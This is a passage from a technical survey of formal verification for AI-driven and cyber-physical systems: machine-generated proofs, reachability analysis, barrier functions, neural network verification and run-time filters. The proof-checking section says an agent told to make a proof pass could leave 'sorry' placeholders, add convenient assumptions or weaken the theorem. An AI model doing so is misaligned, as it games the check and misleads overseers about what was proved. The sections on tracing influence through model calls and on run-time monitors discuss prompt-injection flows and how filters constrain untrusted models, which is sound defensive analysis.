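The seL4 figures come from *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), which also reports 54 per cent on other verification projects. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) cites the file-system result, and the Rust figures come from *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025). The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend. However, the two Claude models were tested on the same 460 tasks, and the 30-percentage-point gap between them suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. Figures for older models therefore probably understate what current ones can do.

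Language models still often fail at some kinds of proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows a theorem from seL4 that language models could not prove even after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that earlier Coq benchmarks consist almost entirely of sequential programs and omit concurrency and shared memory, which make real systems hard to verify. It gives Claude Code, a general programming agent running on Opus 4.7, whole lemmas to prove in these areas.

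Agents can also repair old proofs. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old proof about memory operations that no longer passed after the proving tool changed. An agent fixed it in about an hour, although Ochem had expected several days of work. This is one case, reported by an executive of the company that sells the tool, but such maintenance is a large part of the cost of verified software.

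### Why the prover can be untrusted

Someone who receives a proof does not need to know how its author found it. A language model may propose W → C for a bad reason or by luck, but the table of four actions still shows that the condition works. If the model proposes "H is false" alone, the check fails at "write". An unreliable author therefore wastes time but cannot get a false theorem past a sound checker.

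The checker then belongs to the trusted base, so its designers keep it small. In Isabelle/HOL, only a small core of code can accept a theorem, and every automatic tool or AI agent has to go through that core. A separate small program can recheck the finished proof. The seL4 Foundation considers a mistake by the checker much less likely than a false assumption about the hardware or boot code. Large automatic verifiers such as those in the competition offer less protection when they return only "safe", because the trusted base then includes the entire tool.

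The checker also accepts whatever theorem and assumptions it receives. Isabelle users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the system then treats the statement as proved. The seL4 team finished its proof on 29 July 2009 by removing the last "sorry". An agent told to make a proof pass could leave a "sorry" in place, add a convenient assumption or weaken the theorem. Software can search for "sorry", list every assumption and compare the theorem with an approved copy, but a person has to decide whether the approved copy is right.

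Heiser explains that this review cannot become a proof because people's expectations of a system are informal, so there is no formal statement to compare the specification with. The seL4 team narrowed the gap by proving that its specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, which are closer to what users care about, but people still have to read the definitions of those properties.

AWS has tried to make this review easier for customers who cannot write formal specifications. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes IAM Access Analyzer, which computes what a customer's existing policies allow and lets the customer mark which findings are intended. A customer can recognise an unfamiliar account in a list without knowing any logic. However, a customer who approves every finding without reading it can leave strangers with access, even though the analysis is correct.

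## Bounding the reachable states of physical systems

The file-permission agent moves in steps, so a solver can check its four actions one at a time. A car or a chemical reactor changes continuously and passes through infinitely many states between any two moments. Engineers therefore describe how fast each quantity changes:

ẋ = f(x, u, w)

The state x is a list of numbers, such as a position and a speed, and ẋ is its rate of change. The controller chooses the control input u, for example how hard to brake. The disturbance w comes from the environment, for example a gust of wind or a slope in the road. The engineer assumes only that w stays within fixed bounds, and the proof has to cover every way it can vary within them. Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS* that it is not safe to ignore a disturbance with a probability of 5 per cent, because it may still occur at some point during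 a long drive.

### How much room a car needs

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v, with ḋ = −v and v̇ = u, where u is the acceleration. States with d below 0 are unacceptable. The brakes can slow the car by at most a = 5 m/s², so from 20 m/s it needs v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 m to stop.

If the brakes take half a second to respond and the car holds its speed in the meantime, it needs another 10 m, or 50 m in all. If it may also accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay, it covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 44.1 m to stop, for a total of about 54.4 m. If the designer overlooks the acceleration and allows only 50 m, the car can hit the obstacle at 6.6 m/s, or 24 km/h.

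Fulton and Platzer give a general rule for this situation. The car may accelerate at rate A for a reaction time T only if

d > vT + (A + wₘₐₓ)T²/2 + (v + (A + wₘₐₓ)T)² / (2(a − wₘₐₓ))

where wₘₐₓ is the largest disturbance. The first two terms give the distance covered before the brakes act, and the last gives the braking distance from the higher speed. With wₘₐₓ = 0.5 m/s², which could represent a slight downhill slope, the 54.4 m becomes 60.5 m. The rule is part of a model for KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

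### Moving a whole set forward

A forward reachability tool starts with the set of all possible starting states and computes where that set can go. The tool has to store the set in a simple shape, and a common choice is the zonotope, which has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₘ called generators:

Z = {c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 for every i}

A rectangle is a zonotope with two generators at right angles. Adding generators gives a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel, or the equivalent shape in higher dimensions. If the system is linear, the tool moves the shape forward in time by multiplying the centre and each generator by a matrix. To include a new disturbance, it adds a generator.

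Let p be the distance the braking car has travelled. Initially, p is within 1 m of 0 and the speed is within 0.5 m/s of 20 m/s. The car brakes at 5 m/s², plus or minus a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² that, for simplicity, changes only once a second. In the first second, the centre moves from (0, 20) to (17.5, 15). The generator for the initial speed error changes from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), because a car that starts 0.5 m/s faster travels 0.5 m further in that second. The disturbance adds the generator (0.25, 0.5).

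| Time | Distance travelled (m) | Speed (m/s) | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −1 to 1 | 19.5 to 20.5 | 2 |
| 1 s | 15.75 to 19.25 | 14 to 16 | 3 |
| 2 s | 27 to 33 | 8.5 to 11.5 | 4 |
| 3 s | 32.75 to 42.25 | 3 to 7 | 5 |
| 4 s | 33 to 47 | −2.5 to 2.5 | 6 |

In the worst case, the car is at 47 m after four seconds and still moving at 2.5 m/s. It stops 0.7 m later, so it doesn't reach an obstacle at 50 m if the brakes act immediately.

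The negative speeds in the last row come from an error in the model, which lets the brakes push a stopped car backwards. Adding a second mode, "stopped", which the car enters when v reaches 0, would fix this and make the model a hybrid automaton. The tool would then have to cut the zonotope where v = 0. The remaining piece is usually not a zonotope, so the tool would enclose it in a new one and lose some precision.

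For this car, separate intervals for p and v would give the same ranges, but they give much looser bounds on systems that oscillate. Suppose a square of states turns by 45 degrees at each step. A tool that encloses the result in an upright box each time makes the box √2 times wider per step, so after a full turn the box is 16 times too wide. A zonotope turns with the states and keeps its size.

Real tools also have to account for the states reached between time steps and merge generators when the list gets too long. If the equations are nonlinear, a tool can replace them with linear ones and treat the bounded error as a further disturbance. The error grows with the size of the set, so the tool may need to split the starting set and analyse each piece.

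### Working backwards from the crash

The forward calculation tests one way of driving the car. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves the safety game for continuous quantities. It finds the losing states, from which the disturbance can force a failure no matter how the car is driven. *Contract2Reach* (2026) uses a version that counts only failures within a fixed time T and leaves out the disturbance.

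The method gives each state a value V. In the braking example, V is the smallest distance from the obstacle that the car will ever have if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. If time moves in steps and f gives the next state, then

V(x) = min{ d, maxᵤ min_w V(f(x, u, w)) }

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the version without w. The smallest distance ever is either the present one or the smallest one still to come. The controller picks u to make the future value large, and the disturbance then picks w to make it small. As the steps get shorter, this becomes a differential equation:

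min{ d − V, maxᵤ min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0

Here ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the car moves. With a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s², the solution for the braking car is V = d − v²/9. Under full braking and the worst disturbance, the car slows at 4.5 m/s² and V stays constant, so the second term is 0. At 20 m/s, a crash is unavoidable if the obstacle is closer than 44.4 m. Without the disturbance, V = d − v²/10 and the limit is 40 m.

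Most systems have no such simple formula, so a solver computes V at the points of a grid. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), this restricts the method to about six dimensions on standard hardware. With 40 points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has 4.1 billion points and takes up 33 gigabytes at eight bytes per point. A seventh dimension would take 1.3 terabytes. The solution is exact in principle, but values between grid points are approximate, so a safety argument needs a margin for the approximation error.

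The controller that maximises V is also abrupt. It always uses an extreme input when the control enters the equations linearly, as it does here. A filter that steps in only at V = 0 would let the driver do anything until the last moment and then brake as hard as possible.

Neural networks can estimate V without a grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) report accurate values on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions, and their learned filter avoided collisions on a small physical racing car. However, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* warns that replacing the exact V with a learned one does not automatically preserve the guarantee, although learned filters had a perfect safety record in two case studies.

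### Barrier certificates

An engineer who can guess a suitable formula does not need to compute any reachable set. The condition d ≥ 0 is a natural first guess, but it fails for the same reason that "H is false" failed for the file-permission agent. A car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies the condition and will break it a twentieth of a second later. The missing fact is that the car still has room to stop, which suggests

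h = d − v²/(2a)

This is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. A function like h is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions, which match the three proof obligations for an inductive invariant:

- Start: h is at least 0 in every starting state.
- Step: h never decreases, whatever the permitted disturbance.
- Safety: h is below 0 in every unacceptable state.

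For a car that brakes fully without a disturbance, ḣ = −v − v(−a)/a = 0, so h stays constant. If the car starts with h ≥ 0, it never passes the obstacle, and the proof covers all future time. With the disturbance of 0.5 m/s², h could shrink, so the certificate has to use the weaker braking of 4.5 m/s². This gives d − v²/9, which is the same function as V.

Software can search for certificates in more complicated systems. PRoTECT, a tool for systems whose equations are polynomials, writes the certificate as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and uses an optimiser to search for values that satisfy the conditions. It shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, because a polynomial of a higher degree might work.

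### From a certificate to a limit on the controls

The certificate so far covers only a car that always brakes fully. A control barrier function leaves the controller free to choose u as long as h does not fall too fast:

ḣ ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive, and h can then shrink towards 0 but never pass it. For the braking car without a disturbance, ḣ = −v − vu/a. Substituting this into the condition gives

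−v − vu/a ≥ −αh

and solving for u, with v above 0, gives the highest permitted acceleration:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

At d = 50 m and v = 20 m/s, h is 50 − 40 = 10 m. With α = 1 per second, u ≤ 5(10/20 − 1) = −2.5, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The required braking increases as the car gets closer.

| Distance at 20 m/s | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
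| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (coasting) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The function h is usable as a barrier because, while h is at least 0, the rule never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver. Using d itself would not work because its rate of change, −v, does not contain u, so the condition would not limit the acceleration.

A larger α allows later and harder braking. At 50 m, α = 0.5 requires braking of 3.75 m/s², while α = 2 lets the car coast. Allowing for a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s², with h = d − v²/9, raises the braking required in the same state with α = 1 from 2.5 to 3.75 m/s².

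The condition also has to hold at every moment, but a computer updates its commands only at intervals. Take a car 42 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, with a filter that updates every half second. With α = 10, the formula permits coasting, and at the next update the car is 32 m away and cannot stop in time. With α = 1, the formula requires braking of 4.5 m/s², and at the next update h is still about 1 m. A designer has to build the delay into the barrier, as Fulton and Platzer's rule does, or prove that the chosen α keeps the system safe between updates.

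### Choosing a method

| | Forward sets | Hamilton-Jacobi | Barrier functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A fixed controller, a starting set and bounds on the disturbance | Bounds on the control and the disturbance | A candidate formula for h, or equations in which software can search for one |
| Number of dimensions | Thousands for linear systems, far fewer for nonlinear ones | About six on a grid | Checking h is often cheap, but finding it gets hard quickly |
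| Source of caution | The set grows over time, especially in nonlinear systems | None in principle, but the grid adds error | A poor h forbids states that are safe |
| Time covered | Usually a fixed period | A fixed period or for ever | For ever |

The annual ARCH competition shows what current tools can do. Its organisers do not rank the entrants, and the developers choose the benchmarks together. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes eight problems on linear systems and two tools, CORA and JuliaReach. The largest problem solved was a model of heat spreading through a block, with temperatures at 125,000 points. CORA took 1,193 seconds to bound the highest temperature at the centre. The guarantee is deterministic, because the bound covers every starting temperature in the permitted range without using sampling or probability. Neither tool solved the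 version with a million points.

The heat model is easier than its size suggests because it has no control inputs or disturbances. The guarantee also covers the grid of points rather than the block itself. The highest temperature at the centre is 0.0297 with 1,000 points and 0.0116 with 125,000, so a correct proof about the coarser model would be wrong about the block by a factor of more than two. Random problems that the developers could not see in advance may be a better guide to everyday use. CORA solved one with 5,000 state variables and five uncertain inputs in 26.7 seconds, but JuliaReach solved none with more than 100 variables.

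A forward calculation can sometimes cover unlimited time too. For three cars driving in a line with a radio link that can fail, CORA enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds by 1 per cent and checked that the cars' states later fell back inside it. The enlarged set serves as an inductive invariant. The proof took 162 seconds.

Nonlinear systems remain much harder. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested six tools on seven problems. One was a car that follows a planned path through traffic despite measurement errors and disturbances to its steering and acceleration. Three tools proved that the car avoids collisions. JuliaReach took 32 seconds, CORA 152 and DynIbex 573. JuliaReach cannot handle disturbances that vary over time and treated them as unknown constants, so its proof covers fewer situations. On a pair of linked oscillators,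 CORA had to split the set of starting states into 13 pieces and took 571 seconds.

Two other problems in the same report show how much time a good invariant can save. In a model of a chemical reaction, the tools had to track the sum of three concentrations. On the hardest version, the four tools that computed reachable sets took between 217 and 6,432 seconds. KeYmaera X took 0.2 seconds, because the three rates of change add up to 0, so the sum cannot change. On a seven-variable model of enzymes, PRoTECT found a barrier certificate in 4.4 seconds and proved safety for unlimited time, though the task required only 20 time units. But PRoTECT could not attempt the traffic problem, because the car's equations contain a cosine and are not polynomials. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate category for machines with neural-network controllers.

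### SanDRA: checking a language model's driving

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, use reachability analysis to check driving decisions that a language model proposes. Their system, SanDRA, works as follows:

1. Software describes the road, the car and the surrounding traffic in words.
2. The language model returns three pairs of actions, ranked from best to worst. Each pair combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, left or right).
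3. SanDRA translates each pair into temporal logic. "Stop", for example, becomes FG(standstill), which means that the car eventually comes to rest and stays at rest. SanDRA can add traffic rules to the formula.
4. It computes the states that the car can reach while obeying the formula and staying clear of the places where other vehicles might be.
5. If this set becomes empty before the end of the planning period, SanDRA rejects the pair and tries the next one. It passes the first acceptable pair to the controller or the path planner.
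6. If no pair is acceptable, or the language model does not answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe plan that SanDRA has prepared in parallel, such as braking to a standstill.

One of the traffic rules requires a safe distance from the vehicle ahead:

d_safe = v²/(2a) − v_lead²/(2a_lead) + v·t

Here t is the reaction time, and v_lead and a_lead are the lead vehicle's speed and maximum deceleration. For a stationary obstacle and a half-second delay, the formula gives the 50 m from the braking example. If the lead vehicle is also moving at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², it travels 25 m before it stops, so a gap of 25 m is enough.

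In one test, a car approached a junction in a German town at 7.7 m/s and the user told it to "drive faster". The language model GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. The reachable set became empty at step 24 of 25 because the car ahead blocked all the remaining space. The second suggestion, to change lanes at the same speed, also failed. The third, to slow down in the same lane, passed until Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules. The car was too close to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids, so it followed the fail-safe plan.

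Like the zonotope calculations, SanDRA over-approximates reachable sets, in its case partly by treating the car as a point with limited acceleration. An over-large set causes only false alarms in the zonotope calculations, but in SanDRA it can make an action seem possible when a real car has no safe path. An empty set does prove that an action is impossible. If the set is not empty, the planner still has to find a safe path, and the guarantee depends on the fail-safe plan being available if it cannot.

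Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving agent based on a language model, in a motorway simulator. They used three traffic settings with ten starting situations each and ran every situation three times. SanDRA predicted either the other cars' most likely paths or the set of all positions they could reach.

| System | Runs without a collision, by setting | Distance travelled in the second setting | Time in fail-safe mode in the second setting |
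|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | 94.8 m | None |
| SanDRA, likely paths | 83%, 73%, 83% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, likely paths and traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all possible positions | 100%, 100%, 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all possible positions and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

When SanDRA checked only against the other cars' likely paths, it had more collisions than DiLu in the lightest traffic, since a check against a wrong prediction can approve an action that leads to a crash. Checking against all possible positions eliminated the collisions and, in the second setting, only slightly reduced the distance driven. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance more, partly because most runs began with the cars too close together and SanDRA had to brake first. Thirty simulated situations are too few to establish that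 collisions are rare. The proof is stronger evidence, but it holds only if the other drivers stay within the assumed limits.

Speed is a practical problem because of the language model's response time, not the verification. Verification took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel 111 m. A small Qwen3 model running on the researchers' own computer took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of actions without a language model was faster than waiting for either model, so SanDRA needs the language model only to choose which safe action to prefer, not to find one.

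## Bounding what a neural network component can output

The braking car's controller was a short formula, so an engineer could put it straight into the calculation. Many machines instead use a neural network to choose an action or estimate a distance from a camera image. The engineer has to bound what the network can output before applying the methods for physical systems.

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and then usually applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0.

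### Passing a range of inputs through the network

Interval analysis can overestimate the range of a network's output. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units that compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output a + b. Interval analysis puts a and b each in [0, 1], so it puts the output in [0, 2]. But the output is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. The bound is too high because interval analysis treats a and b separately and so includes the case where both are 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

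Splitting the input at 0 removes this error. For x in [0, 1], b is 0 and the output is in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], a is 0 and the output is again in [0, 1].

A linear relaxation gets the same answer without a split, because it keeps track of how each unit depends on x. If a unit's input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Here it gives a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and leaves a + b ≤ 1. Zonotopes keep track of x in a similar way. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes how they pass exactly through a layer's weighted sums and over-approximate only the ReLUs.

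Linear bounds are not always exact. For example, a second network has output max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0 at x = 1.

| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| Best linear bounds | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0.75] |
| Best linear bounds after a split at 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |

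If the specification requires the second network's output to stay below 0.6, the linear bounds alone produce a false alarm, which one split removes. Branch-and-bound automates this splitting. The tool computes bounds, stops if they satisfy the specification, and otherwise splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part. It also searches for an actual input that violates the specification, and stops if it finds one. In large networks, tools usually split on whether a particular unit's input is positive or negative, because inputs such as images have too many values to split on directly.

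A unit whose input never changes sign needs no split, because its ReLU is then linear. Each of the other units can double the number of cases, so 300 of them allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Sasaki and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Good bounds rule out most combinations early. A wider range of inputs makes this harder, because more units can change sign.

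### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known early test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, five inputs describing the encounter and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. In 2017, "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" defined ten properties for these networks. One is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

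Reluplex proved some of the properties, found counterexamples to others and timed out on the rest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, say the original runs took between seconds and days. The competition still uses the 186 combinations of network and property, and now allows each tool 116 seconds per combination.

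The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 problems. These are some of the networks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Question |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Does every point in a box of sentence encodings get the same class? |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Does the advice obey the property throughout a range of encounters? |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label survive a change of 1/255 in every colour value? |
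| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Does the label survive small changes to the image? |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Does the label survive changes to some or all pixels? |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, and had one answer marked incorrect. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no answers marked incorrect. Its two developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits problems into subproblems, solved 46 per cent.

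These figures come from benchmarks that the tools' developers voted to include, so they do not show that tools can verify 94 per cent of useful networks. More than a third of the winner's solutions were also counterexamples. A network's size is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, since some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change. In most of the image problems, the tool checks whether the network's label stays the same near one chosen picture. The result does not establish whether that label is right or how the network behaves on other pictures.

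The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, can time out even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen ran it on six such image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, and it timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000. The most accurate classifier labelled 85 per cent of its test images correctly, but the tool could certify only 60 per cent against changes of 2/255.

### Attempts on language models

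Language models are larger still, and their inputs are harder to describe. They read and write text as tokens, which are word fragments, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every prompt. It therefore argues for restricting verification to sets of prompts whose structure an algorithm can exploit.

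The safeNLP benchmark avoids most of the problem by verifying a small classifier that reads the output of a language model. The researchers wrote variations of each sentence, encoded each one as a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording of the same sentence may have an encoding outside it.

Two other 2026 papers used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters in its smallest version. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tries to certify that the model's most likely next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* replaces a mechanism that handles quotation marks in a GPT-2-sized model with a simple symbolic program. It then proves several properties of that mechanism on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and states that this does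 not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

Another approach follows the possible outputs for one prompt. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) keeps some of the continuations that a model may generate and counts everything it drops as a possible violation. Suppose the kept continuations have a total probability of 97 per cent, including 2 per cent for continuations that violate the specification. The true probability of a violation is then between 2 and 5 per cent. This bounds the content of the output, but only for that prompt.

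### Why one safe output is not enough

VNN-COMP problems usually concern a single use of a network, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each output changes the next input. In a version of the aircraft problem called VerticalCAS, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the previous advisory determines which network runs next. Even if each advisory is sensible by itself, a sequence of them can lead to a near miss, which in the benchmark means the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

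Small errors can also build up. Suppose a network's acceleration command is always within 0.1 m/s² of the intended value. If nothing corrects the error, the car can be 5 m from its intended position after 10 seconds and 20 m after 20 seconds. Feedback can limit this buildup. If each step halves the deviation and then adds an error of at most 0.1, a deviation that starts below 0.2 never exceeds 0.2.

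The analysis can add its own errors if it keeps separate intervals for related quantities, as in Astrée's X − 0.2X example. Suppose the state x starts in [−1, 1], a network outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The true range halves at every step, but separate intervals for x and u give [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and about ±58 after ten, when the true range is about ±0.001. Tools such as CROWN-Reach therefore pass the relation between x and u from the network analysis to the equations of motion.

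Tracking the relation still takes a lot of computation, so closed-loop benchmarks use much smaller networks and short periods. Sasaki and colleagues' cruise-control problem uses a network with five layers of 20 units. The tools must show that the car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead starts to brake, and the network runs 50 times in that period.

An inductive invariant can avoid the long calculation of reachable states step by step. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP combines a controller, the equations of motion and a learned barrier certificate in a single network. The verifier checks the certificate's conditions for every state in a bounded region, and if they hold, the guarantee covers any number of steps. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the systems have two to six dimensions.

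### Proofs over real numbers, networks in floating point

Most verification algorithms reason about real numbers, but a computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and later subtracts 100,000,000. For an input of 1, the output is 1 over the real numbers but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. A proof over the real numbers that this output is at least 0.5 would therefore not hold for the running program.

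The order of operations also affects the result. If the computer subtracted the large number before adding the 1, it would get the right answer. Two processors or software libraries can add the same numbers in different orders, so a network may satisfy its specification on one machine and violate it on another. The verifier may also use floating-point arithmetic, and its rounding can make a bound slightly too tight.

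One way to account for rounding is to leave a margin, like the one for the reactor's pressure gauge. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, the engineer proves a limit of 0.599 instead of 0.6. The bound on the rounding error must hold for every permitted order of operations. The verifier can also round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that its own arithmetic never excludes a possible value.

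VNN-COMP had a related problem with counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke a constraint within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both counted as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they computed its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool got full points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because borderline cases still depend on the chosen software.

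In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would catch many bugs in verifiers. NeuralSAT, for example, placed fourth but had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Even a checked proof over real numbers might not hold when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic.

### Perception contracts

Some networks are too large to verify, and for a camera system it is also hard to write down the right answer for every possible image. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a different approach from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The researchers first prove that the vehicle is safe if its perception is perfect. They then work out a limit, called a perception contract, on how much perception error the rest of the system can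 tolerate.

In the braking example, a car with a half-second delay needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If its camera system can overestimate the distance by up to 3 m, the car must begin braking by the time the estimate falls to 53 m. The proof covers any network that stays within the 3 m limit, so a manufacturer can replace the network without repeating the proof about the brakes.

Someone still has to show that the network stays within the limit. Mitra's group offers a statistical guarantee, which depends on the conditions in the test data, such as fog or glare. Even a low error rate can matter over time. A network that processes ten images a second and exceeds the limit on one image in 1,000 will exceed it about 36 times an hour. In early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental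 aircraft.

### Tracing influence through a language-model call

A perception contract needs an error measurable in units such as metres. A language model's text usually has no such measure, but an engineer can ask the narrower question of which inputs influence it. This matters if a program puts a stranger's email into a prompt and later runs a command that the model wrote. Ordinary data-flow analysis follows data by reading the program's code, so it cannot trace data through the model call.

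*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng et al., 2026) defines 25 labels for how an input to a model appears in its output. An input may appear word for word, as a summary, as a yes-or-no decision or as a shell command, or it may have no visible effect. Four labels mean the content does not get through: the model ignored the input, lacked context, lacked a capability or refused. If every label on an input is one of these four, the analysis treats the path from that input to the output as blocked.

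Researchers collected 8,119 input-output pairs from open-source Python programs, had three language models label them, and kept each label that at least two models chose. The agreement score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.72 on a sample of 200 pairs that two of the researchers also labelled. About 7 per cent of inputs had only blocking labels.

The main test was to determine whether an attacker who controls an input could influence a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. Human reviewers had judged this possible in 110 of 353 cases.

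| Method | Share of warnings that were right | Share of real flows found |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that every input gets through | 31.2% | 100% |
| Best language model without the labels (DeepSeek-v4) | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| Labels plus GPT-5.5 to analyse the code | 72.5% | 93.6% |

The bottom row implies 7 missed flows and 39 false alarms, but the paper's discussion of errors gives 17 of each. The method was also tested on six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, before and after each was repaired, and it classified all 12 cases correctly. Six vulnerabilities are too few to estimate the error rate well.

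The labels help find bugs, but they do not prove that a path is blocked. Xu and colleagues claim soundness only relative to the labels, meaning the analysis misses nothing if the labels are right. The labels come from running each prompt with a plausible input, and an attacker can choose a different one. A model that ignores an ordinary email may obey a carefully worded one. In the test, 4 of the 30 cases labeled "ignored" were real flows. Only the analysis in the top row of the table is a true over-approximation, and more than two-thirds of its warnings are false.

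Knowing that an input can influence the output also does not limit what the output can contain. A program that checks the finished text can enforce some limits, but not every limit exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide whether a text obeys a policy, any program that blocks every violation must also block infinitely many permitted texts. If texts have a maximum length, a program that enforces the policy exactly is possible in principle, but the proof does not show how to build one.

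A component's output is much easier to bound when the program needs to distinguish only a few answers. If the surrounding code accepts "yes" and treats every other reply as "no", the component has two possible outputs, whatever the model writes. As in the file-permission example, the rest of the system has to be safe whichever answer the model gives.

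## Blocking actions at run time

The run-time filter in the file-permission example keeps H false whatever the language model proposes. The filter has one rule, "no write while C is false", which an engineer can check in minutes. No current verifier can bound the output of a language model with billions of weights.

A filter can replace a proof about a component if four conditions hold:

- Every action that could contribute to an unacceptable state passes through the filter.
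- The filter has correct values for the facts that its rules mention.
- The component cannot change the filter, its rules or its record of the state.
- In every state that the system can reach, the filter has at least one response that is safe whatever the environment does next.

The engineer then verifies the filter and the interface, the code that turns each request into an action. The component can still propose anything.

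On its security blog, AWS recommends this arrangement for AI agents, with a deterministic layer outside the agent, because the model's plan cannot be trusted. It argues that a hard-coded workflow removes the flexibility that was the reason for using a language model, and that relying mainly on human approval can lead to approval fatigue.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a single run and stop it.

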